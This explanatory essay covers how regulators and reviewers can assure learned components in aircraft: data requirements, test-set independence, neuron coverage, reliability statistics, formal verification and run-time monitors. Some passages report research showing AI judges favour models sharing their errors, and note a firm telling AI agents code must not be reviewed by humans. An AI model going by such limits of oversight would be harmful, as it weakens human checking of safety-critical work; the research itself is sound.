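The FAA certified the 737 MAX 7, the smallest MAX, on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. Boeing (2026) said that the test programme began in 2018 and that flight testing revealed the anti-ice problem.

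The FAA then certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) describes it as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, which include more documentation of safety assessments and more evaluation of human factors. The MAX 10 has an improved angle-of-attack system, which Boeing plans to introduce across the MAX family.

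Boeing has also regained the power to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

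Few decisions about delegation have rested on such a direct comparison. However, Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results, which gave them strong reason to be careful. The comparison also covered only whether each finished aircraft matched the approved design and was safe to fly. Both 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had been built with MCAS as approved, so similar findings on finished aircraft are little evidence of how well Boeing's designees would judge the next new flight-control function.

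## What can an independent reviewer check when behaviour is learned?

The engineers who missed the flaw in MCAS could read its requirements and compare the code with them. Suppose a reviewer has to check a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose. For each picture, the network gives the positions of the runway's four corners, which the autopilot uses to line up for landing. The maker has trained the network and frozen its weights. The reviewer can ask for the same records as for any other avionics software, but will learn little from several of them about what the network does.

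In 2021, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, known as the Statement of Concerns, examined whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. It concluded that traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The Statement's concerns included gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour that is hard to predict, and the loss of the usual links between requirements and design.

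### When pictures become part of the specification

A conventional team would refine the requirement "find the runway" until a programmer could write code from it. That approach fails here at the first attempt, because "a grey four-sided shape with white stripes" doesn't fit a runway covered in snow and can fit a straight road.

Engineers can still write the requirements above that level, such as how often the network must find the runway, how many pixels its answer may be off by, and what it must do when no runway is in view. They can also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks makers to define this domain with measurable parameters, such as the camera's brightness and the blur from vibration, and to have experts review their ranges. A reviewer can therefore still ask what the autopilot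 will do if the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, which is the kind of question that nobody pressed hard enough about MCAS.

Below that level, labelled images serve as the detailed requirements. Nobody has written down what a runway looks like in fog, so the labelled images of foggy runways are the only specification of it. EASA therefore asks for requirements on the data, including its origin, accuracy, annotation and completeness.

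A reviewer can read those requirements, but it is much harder to tell whether the pictures meet them. EASA describes one method that divides the domain into boxes and counts the pictures in each. Six parameters, such as distance, time of day and rainfall, with five ranges each, give 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. If a box for wet runways at dusk is empty, the reviewer knows which pictures are missing and can ask for them.

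But the boxes only cover parameters that somebody thought of. EASA says it is impossible to list every background that could appear in a picture. Slides from EASA's research project on approving machine learning report that completeness often goes unaddressed and that few tools exist for checking it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still calls it an open question how makers should meet EASA's objectives, since the agency does not prescribe tools or processes. The paper proposes deriving the domain step by step from a description of how people will use the system, so that a reviewer can at least see why each parameter is there.

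### Readable code, unreadable weights

An auditor could trace the spoiler program's wheel-speed requirement to a particular line of code, but no single weight in the runway network corresponds to "find wet runways", because nearly every weight affects the answer to nearly every picture.

Without trace links, a reviewer can still look for a missing function by testing the network on wet runways, but has no good way to look for an unwanted one. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a framework supported by the FAA that includes a separate property called innocuity, which means that any part of the system not required for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect. Showing innocuity for a written program starts with identifying the parts that are not required, and nobody can identify those parts in a network.

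Reviewers can still trace a network's training data and weights to their origins. EASA wants makers to be able to trace every data set back to its source and reproduce each operation they performed on it. A reviewer could pick one training picture and find out which flight it came from, who marked the runway in it and whether anyone later cropped it. The reviewer could also confirm that the weights on the aircraft came from the recorded training run. If investigators later find a batch of bad markings, they can use these records to identify which versions of the network were trained on it.

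The reviewer can also read the inference code, the program that runs the finished network on the aircraft. It loads a picture, multiplies and adds, and outputs the positions of four corners. An experienced reviewer might notice if it swaps the red and blue values or runs out of memory on a large picture. DO-178C works for this code much as it does for any other.

Makers train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on smaller ones, often by rounding the weights, so checking that the converted network still matches the original deserves particular care. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that conversion can introduce subtle differences, and that engineers can verify the match only after they have integrated the converted network into the system or its software. Engineers can do this by running the same pictures through both versions and comparing the answers. Unlike most tests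 of a network, this one has a known right answer for every picture, which is the original network's answer.

The inference code would be the same whatever images the weights were trained on, so reviewing it can't show what the system has learned. Every reviewer could correctly approve the code, and the autopilot could still line up with a motorway instead of a runway.

### Full coverage from a single picture

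Structural coverage fails for a related reason. In a common design, each neuron (a small unit of the network) adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is above zero, or zero if it is not. The inference code needs only one short loop for this, with one decision, whether the total is above zero. A single picture, whether of a runway or a cow, sends thousands of totals through that loop, some positive and some negative, so it runs every statement in the loop and produces both outcomes of the decision. Since the decision has only one condition, this also satisfies MC/DC, the measure required at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that one test case can give 100% coverage.

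In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage* with their testing tool DeepXplore. A tester chooses a threshold and counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds that threshold for at least one test image. If 7,200 of 10,000 neurons are covered, coverage is 72%. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the reasoning is that network states rarely produced by ordinary inputs are more likely to go with errors on unusual inputs. The survey lists more than a dozen later variants, some based on combinations of neurons.

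In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that generating test inputs to raise neuron coverage made the tests worse. The inputs exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

Newer coverage measures have not solved the problem. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on five language models. If coverage revealed errors, inputs that made a model fail should have raised it much more than inputs that merely contained noise. The difference was 0.32%, which suggests that failing inputs raised coverage mostly because they were new. The measures were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 set-ups, coverage rose as it should when the test inputs were more widely spread.

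One of the leading measures in that study is based on how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that this measure is not a coverage criterion, because its value has no upper limit and testers cannot know how much remains to be covered.

Structural coverage is useful in avionics because when no test reached a branch of the spoiler program, for example, the team could read the branch and work out why. Even a better measure of neuron coverage would not allow this, because there is no branch to read if neuron 4,117 never exceeds its threshold. Neuron coverage may be worth using as a rough check that test pictures are varied, but counting the pictures in each box checks this in terms a pilot could understand.

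### Test pictures that share the same gaps

Since reading the network reveals so little, a reviewer has to rely more on checks from outside it. The most important is a test on pictures the network has not seen. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should have "no common data point" with the training data, though it may relax this for less critical systems.

A maker can meet that rule and still have a weak test. Suppose a camera films 60 landings at 30 frames a second, and a program shuffles the frames and sends a fifth of them to the test set. No frame is in both sets, but nearly every test frame has a neighbour in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The network can score well by memorising those landings.

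Splitting the pictures into training and test sets by landing is better than shuffling them, and splitting by airport is better still. Suppose the network finds the runway in 98% of pictures from airports in its training data and 85% of pictures from other airports. A test on shuffled pictures would give about 98%, while a test on airports kept out of training would give about 85%. An airline that plans to fly to new airports needs the lower figure. A reviewer can find out which one the maker reported by asking how it divided the data.

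Even then, the training and test sets can lack the same conditions. If the maker filmed every landing in summer, neither set contains snow. EASA lists several such errors, including collecting data from a single source and using a different camera in development than in service. It also warns about people or tools removing supposed outliers. In EASA's process, the maker divides the data only after collecting, marking and cleaning it, so a mistake at any of those steps can affect both sets. An engineer who deletes blurred pictures as defective may remove every example of rain on the lens, so that the network is neither trained nor tested on it.

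A second organisation could collect the test pictures instead. It would work from the description of the operational design domain, choose its own airports and seasons, and never see the training pictures. This would resemble the US Navy's use of a separate laboratory to check the Trident software. Collecting pictures this way would cost much more than shuffling frames, and "no common data point" does not require it, but it is the only one of these arrangements that gives someone other than the developer a chance to notice that snow is missing.

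The second organisation should also keep the pictures to itself. If the network fails the test, engineers will change the data or the training and try again, and after several rounds they may have tuned the network to the test. EASA says that repeating the test after such changes may require a new, independent test set. A reviewer should therefore ask how many times the maker has used the test set, as well as what the final score was.

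### Annotators with the same instructions

A test also needs correct answers, which people usually supply by marking the runway in each picture. If they consistently make the same mistake, the network learns it during training and the test then counts it as correct.

A reviewer can have a second person mark the same pictures and compare the results. This catches slips, such as a misplaced corner, but not mistakes in the instructions both people follow. At some airports, for example, aircraft must not touch down before a painted line well beyond the start of the pavement. If the instructions say "mark the corners of the paved area", both annotators will mark the start of the pavement and agree, and the network will then guide aircraft to land short of the line. As with the altitude alert, the requirement is wrong, but here it is in the annotators' instruction sheet, where it is harder to notice.

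Two annotators can also make the same mistake when their instructions are correct. If a picture shows a runway in thick fog, both may guess that the runway continues in a straight line from the lights they can see. Pictures that one annotator marks wrongly are often hard for the other too, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

EASA allows the maker to write the annotation rules, review them, and either label the pictures itself or hire a supplier, but it calls for special attention to checking the labels. A reviewer who wants more independence can ask for the position of the runway corners in each picture to be calculated from the aircraft's recorded position and angle and the runway's surveyed coordinates. This method can also be wrong. If the aircraft is landing at 70 metres a second, a clock error of a tenth of a second puts its recorded position off by seven metres. But each method can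 expose the other's mistakes, because fog affects only the annotators and clock errors affect only the calculation.

### Would a second model notice?

The maker might also train a second network and compare its answers with those of the first. This is N-version programming with learned systems, and it takes little extra work because nobody has to write the second version by hand. How well it works depends on how often both networks are wrong at once and whether they then give the same wrong answer. If both place the runway 30 metres too far left, comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

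The largest studies of this question concern language models answering multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the published answers of hundreds of models from two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
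| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, comparing two models would on average have missed 60% of the cases in which both were wrong. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but buying from different companies did not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and design.

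*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just because they are usually right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, the excess is 9 points out of a possible 18, a similarity of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper refines this calculation by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

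The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, so a reviewer that shares the author's misconceptions will tend to approve them.

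Voting among many models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them a model had the right answer but voting did not produce it. Models can also share errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

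These figures do not transfer directly to networks that process camera images of runways. Language models learn from much the same text, and they tend to pick the same plausible wrong option on a multiple-choice test. Two teams with their own aircraft and cameras might produce networks that differ more. But if both teams fine-tune the same public image network, which is common practice, a reviewer should expect shared errors.

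Choosing dissimilar models seems to reduce how often they fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. The more two models' texts shrink when compressed together rather than separately, the more patterns they share. On ten separate benchmarks, shared failure, corrected for chance, averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Halving the overlap is worthwhile, but multiplying the two models' failure rates would still underestimate how often both fail. A maker who wants credit for a second network has to measure how often the two fail together, on pictures that neither team chose.

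### Looking inside the network

Interpretability tools are meant to show how a network reaches its answers. The best known for images is the heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. If the colour falls on the approach lights instead of the runway, the network may fail at an airport without those lights, and the reviewer can test it with pictures from such airports.

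Heatmaps can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random ones. The networks could no longer recognise anything, but some methods still produced very similar heatmaps. Those methods were mostly highlighting edges in the picture. A reviewer should run this check on any heatmap tool before trusting it.

With other tools, a reviewer can find patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as painted stripes, and then suppress a pattern to see how the answer changes. This is better evidence than a heatmap because it tests a cause. But as of 2026, such tools can explain only parts of what a large network does, and none gives a complete account that could replace reading the code. A reviewer can use them to find that a network relies on the wrong thing, but not to show that it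 contains no other unwanted behaviour.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers and certifiers to have enough explanation to justify the network's behaviour, and pilots to have enough to use its output. Suggested techniques include heatmaps and rules extracted from the network. Where the network cannot be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures.

How much a reviewer can check depends largely on the size of the problem. Luettig and colleagues built a small network that recognises which type of LED is connected to an aircraft computer from the voltage measured at several currents. All the reference data fits on one graph, so an engineer can see where the curves for two colours are close enough to be confused. A camera picture has a million or more pixels, and no graph can show how a network responds to all of them.

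### Code that AI wrote and people can still read

AI also writes conventional programs. If a language model writes the spoiler software, a reviewer can still trace each line of code to a requirement, run the tests and measure coverage, but the amount of code makes this difficult.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone normally reviews before they are added to the main program.

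| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

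The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is evidence in favour of AI review, at least for ordinary business software. But He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss defects and incidents. Developers also reverse a change only if someone notices the problem, and the faults that matter most in avionics may stay hidden for years.

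The strict inspections that Fagan described would not have kept up with the company's developers. In early 2025, a typical pull request there changed 35 lines, so a developer producing 21 a month changed about 740 lines. A team of four inspecting 150 lines an hour would need about 20 person-hours to cover that. By April 2026, the typical pull request had grown to 61 lines and a developer's monthly total to about 2,700, which would take about 72 person-hours. Inspecting each developer's output would then have taken nearly half of one person's working time, not counting preparation.

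Software companies disagree about the role of human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that regards human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved at every step. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The paper also warns that the growing review load can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews.

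In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. It added that if people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the maker should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-330 already treats conventional code generators in a similar way.

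This rule is sensible because it lets a maker use a tool that nobody understands, as long as the checking does not depend on trusting the tool. But it works only if the checking is done "fully" and "independently". A reviewer who approves 40 changes a month without comment is not fully verifying them, and tests are not independent if the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

EASA's paper does not address whether a second AI model could do the verifying, and the studies of shared errors are a good reason not to assume that it could. The second model would also be a tool whose output the maker relies on, so under the same rule it would need qualification unless a person checked its work. Qualifying it would be at least as hard as certifying the runway network, because its behaviour also comes from its weights.

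## How much can tests, proofs and runtime monitors show about a learned model?

A reviewer who cannot read a network's behaviour from its weights needs other evidence that it is safe. The maker can test the network heavily, prove mathematically what it can output, or add a simpler program that monitors it and takes over when necessary. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) advises the FAA on all three, but does not address how much evidence would be enough for a function of a given criticality.

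### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). If the rate were 3/*n* or higher, this probability would be at most e⁻³, or about 5%. In this sense, *n* hours without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

| Worst effect of failure | Allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 units running |
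| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 125 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (about 340,000 years) | 3,400 years |

A maker with 100 units and four months for testing could therefore support the rate for a major failure by testing alone, provided nothing fails. Even a system with half the permitted failure rate would fail 1.5 times on average during the test, and would have only a 22% chance of finishing without a failure. Makers who expect some failures have to plan for more tests. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 cases and the true rate is half that, estimating the rate closely enough takes about 7,700 random cases by the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), compared with 3,000 if none fail.

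The limit for catastrophic failures is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the limit would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the test. One idea was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight-control computer after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

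Another idea was to run the tests faster than real time, which can work for a system that rarely has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.1 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that takes one input a month. This approach doesn't help with a runway network that reads 30 pictures a second.

### Starting from something better than ignorance

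These calculations ignore everything the maker knows about how it built the system, which Bayesian statistics can include. An assessor begins with a degree of belief, called a prior, and updates it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini preferred this approach but found that it still did not justify claims of very high reliability. An assessor with no prior opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An assessor who concludes after the same test that the system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed that before the test.

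A good development record does not justify such a belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is 11/12, assuming the new project is like the old ones.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, were more hopeful about self-driving cars. In their method, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". The mathematics then assumes the worst about everything the assessor left unsaid. US drivers have about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so the worst case is that a car which misses its target is only just worse than a human. The calculation is short:

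1. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets its target. The assessor wants 95%, or 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
2. Driving *n* miles without a fatality multiplies the odds by about e^(*n* × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), because the safer car is more likely to manage it.
3. This reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles.

Without any prior belief, the 3/*n* rule requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts only 10% confident needs 476 million.

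Prior confidence reduces the testing needed, but it also supplies most of the final confidence. Someone who starts 95% confident needs no test miles. By the same calculation, an assessor who starts 90% confident that a system is 100 times better than aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour still needs about 750 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple conventional safety system that backs up the learned part, in which case the assessor is mostly trusting the backup.

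Updates increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose the first version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the maker then retrains its network. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs to drive 170 million, which is more than the first version drove. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so 99% confidence would be hard to justify.

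Makers can limit the harm while they collect the miles by deploying vehicles in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a maker moves to the next stage as safe operation makes the predictions for it more favourable. This suits cars better than airliners, because even the first stage with airliners would put hundreds of passengers at risk.

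### When 108,000 pictures are 60 trials

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and pictures from the same approach may not be. A camera that films 60 one-minute approaches at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 pictures. If the network finds the runway in all of them and each picture counts as a trial, the rule puts the failure rate below one picture in 36,000. But if the network's failures come from low sun shining into the lens, the glare lasts for the whole approach, so the network fails on most of that approach's 1,800 pictures or on none. The maker has then run only 60 trials, which only rule out failure on more than one approach in 20. If all 60 approaches were to the same airport, there are fewer than 60 independent trials.

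Software failures often cluster. The inputs to a control system follow a path, and a path that enters a region where the software fails tends to stay there for a while. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if tests might be correlated, a long run of successes first raises the confidence an assessor should have in the software and then, in the worst case, lowers it.

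In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is 75% confident that the system achieves one in 100,000. Even a system that good should fail about 100 times in ten million tests. If it has never failed, the assessor has to suspect that the tests were too easy or that the testers are not noticing failures. A few isolated failures can then leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would. The exception is software so simple that it might contain no faults, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system, because one would expect it to have a perfect record. Salako and Zhao do not think this exception can apply to self-driving software, since it relies on imperfect machine learning.

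A test result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains that a failure probability depends on how often each demand occurs and whether the system fails on it, so the same product can be more reliable for one user than for another. Suppose the runway network fails on one approach in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in snow. If 1% of the test approaches were in snow, the overall failure rate in the test is about one in 670. At an airport where 40% of winter approaches are in snow, the winter failure rate is about one in 50.

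*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes correcting for this by weighting each class of conditions by how often it occurs in real use. The correction works for snow if the test included enough snowy approaches to measure the failure rate in snow. If it included none, the maker would have the correct weight but no failure rate to multiply it by.

### How much worse can a network do on new pictures?

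Learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee. A network usually makes more errors on new pictures than on the ones it trained on, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. EASA asks makers to state a limit on this gap in numbers, and gives one formula for it:

**gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]**

*N* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong, and *d* is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the family could fit perfectly whatever yes-or-no labels they had. If *d* is one million, there is a set of a million pictures that some choice of weights would fit even if a coin toss had decided which ones to label "runway". A good fit to those pictures would therefore not be evidence that the network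 had learned anything about runways.

With *d* at one million, ten million training examples and δ at 1%:

1. ln(2*N*/*d*) is ln(20), or about 3.0.
2. Multiplying by *d* gives 3.0 million. Adding ln(1/δ), which is 4.6, makes no visible difference.
3. Dividing by ten million gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55.

A network that makes errors on 1% of its training pictures is therefore guaranteed only to make errors on less than 56% of new ones. Reducing the gap between the training error rate and the guaranteed limit to one percentage point would take about 124 billion labelled pictures. Real networks usually do much better than the guarantee, so the formula also predicts their error rates poorly. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large models.

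Other formulas measure complexity by the size of the weights. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues warn in *MLEAP*, the final report of a research project for EASA, that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A reviewer who used one to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that does worse on new data.

A separate test set gives a much tighter limit. With 10,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within √[ln(2/0.01) / 20,000], or 1.6 percentage points, of the true one with 99% confidence. The size of the network doesn't affect this limit because the engineers fixed its weights before the test, so it is very important that they keep the test pictures out of training.

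This result is useful for average accuracy, but an uncertainty of 1.6 points is far too coarse for rare failures. The result also holds only if the pictures in service come from the same distribution as the test pictures. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call checking that they do an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. A person or a system has to keep checking this in flight.

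### Proving what a network can output

A test checks one input at a time, while a verifier, a program that analyzes the network's arithmetic, can check every input in a region at once.

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One neuron calculates *a* − *b* and another calculates *b* − *a*, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. The engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

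1. *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron passes on something between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second.
2. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is not good enough.
3. The verifier splits the problem. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second neuron passes on zero, so the sum is at most 1.
4. If *b* is larger, the first neuron passes on zero, and the sum is again at most 1. This completes the proof.

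The two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰. Practical verifiers calculate tighter limits and discard impossible combinations early, so they usually examine only a tiny fraction of the cases.

### Good advice that ends in a collision

The best-known subject for these methods is ACAS Xu, which tells a drone when to turn to avoid another aircraft. ACAS Xu and related systems look up their advice in tables calculated in advance. As *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* explains, these tables are too large to store easily on certified avionics computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the advice using much less memory. An early prototype for ACAS Xu used 45 networks, each with 300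 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a verifier and used it to check ten rules on these networks. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They also found an input, which testers could easily have missed, for which another network broke a rule about when to keep advising a gentle left turn.

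But each of these rules covers only a single piece of advice. Belkacem and colleagues describe the purpose of ACAS Xu as keeping other aircraft outside a protected zone around the drone. That depends on a whole sequence of advice, because the positions change as the drone turns and a network then advises again. A sequence of turns can lead to a collision even if each one looks sensible.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the networks' advice together with the drone's resulting motion. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier cells could lead to them if the drone followed the advice. Where this failed to prove safety, they used smaller cells until they found actual starting positions from which the original networks steered the drone into a collision.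 They found these collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly and another aircraft that flew straight.

The earlier proofs were correct but covered the wrong requirements, or at least too few. A reviewer should therefore ask who chose the properties as well as whether the verifier proved them. The result applies to the early research networks and does not show that the table-based ACAS Xu is unsafe.

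*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a remedy for the errors that compression introduces, a hybrid called Safety Net that saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data stay correct. This is possible because the original table gives the right answer for every entry, so engineers can find each one that a network gets wrong. The method makes the compressed system as good as the table but doesn't establish that the table is safe.

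### No formula for a runway

The runway network has no such table. Its maker would like to prove that the network places the corners within five pixels of their true positions in every picture containing a runway. The proof requires a mathematical description of all such pictures. Nobody can write that description, which is much of the reason for using a network.

Makers can prove a smaller claim instead. They take one picture and show that if each pixel gets brighter or darker by at most two levels out of 256, the network's predicted corners barely move. This is useful because tiny changes can make some networks fail badly. But the proof covers at most five of the 256 levels for each of a camera picture's million pixels, which is a tiny fraction of possible pictures. If the camera moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, a point at the edge of a white stripe can change by 100 levels,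 which the proof does not cover. The proof also shows only that the answer is stable, so if the network misidentified a road as a runway in the original picture, it may do the same in all the others.

Verifiers now handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu. By 2025, VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, had included an image network with more than 100 million weights, but the problems for that network concerned small changes to particular pictures. EASA considers proof a promising way to show that a network is robust, but notes that the methods seem limited to such local evaluations. ACAS Xu was a better candidate for proof because it has only five inputs, so a verifier can divide up the whole range of situations.

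Engineers can also describe the camera and runway with a mathematical model and try to prove that the network works from every position on the approach. The proof covers only the pictures this model produces, which may lack worn paint or raindrops on the lens. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to proofs of ordinary software in 1993, arguing that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

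### A simple program that can take over

If nobody can show that the network is reliable enough, the designers can try to make its failures harmless. In the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped develop, a complex controller runs the system and a simple one can take over. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, calls this kind of arrangement run-time assurance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a similar arrangement for cars, with a doer, a checker and a fallback.

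For the landing system, it could work like this:

1. The network finds the runway in each picture, and the autopilot steers towards it.
2. A monitor calculates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, using satellite positioning and the runway's surveyed coordinates.
3. If the distance exceeds a limit, a switch disconnects the network and hands control to a conventional program that abandons the landing and climbs away.

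The designers have to set the limit so that the recovery still works when it starts late. Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide and the aircraft's outer wheels are four metres from its centreline. The wheels stay on the runway if the aircraft is no more than 18.5 metres off centre. If it can drift sideways at two metres a second and needs three seconds to recover, the monitor has to act six metres before that point. Allowing another 2.5 metres for satellite positioning errors leaves a limit of 10 metres.

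The monitor, the switch and the recovery program contain no learned parts, so engineers can write requirements for them, trace the code to those requirements and measure test coverage in the usual way. The main attraction of this approach is that engineers must produce the demanding evidence for a few thousand lines of readable code instead of millions of weights.

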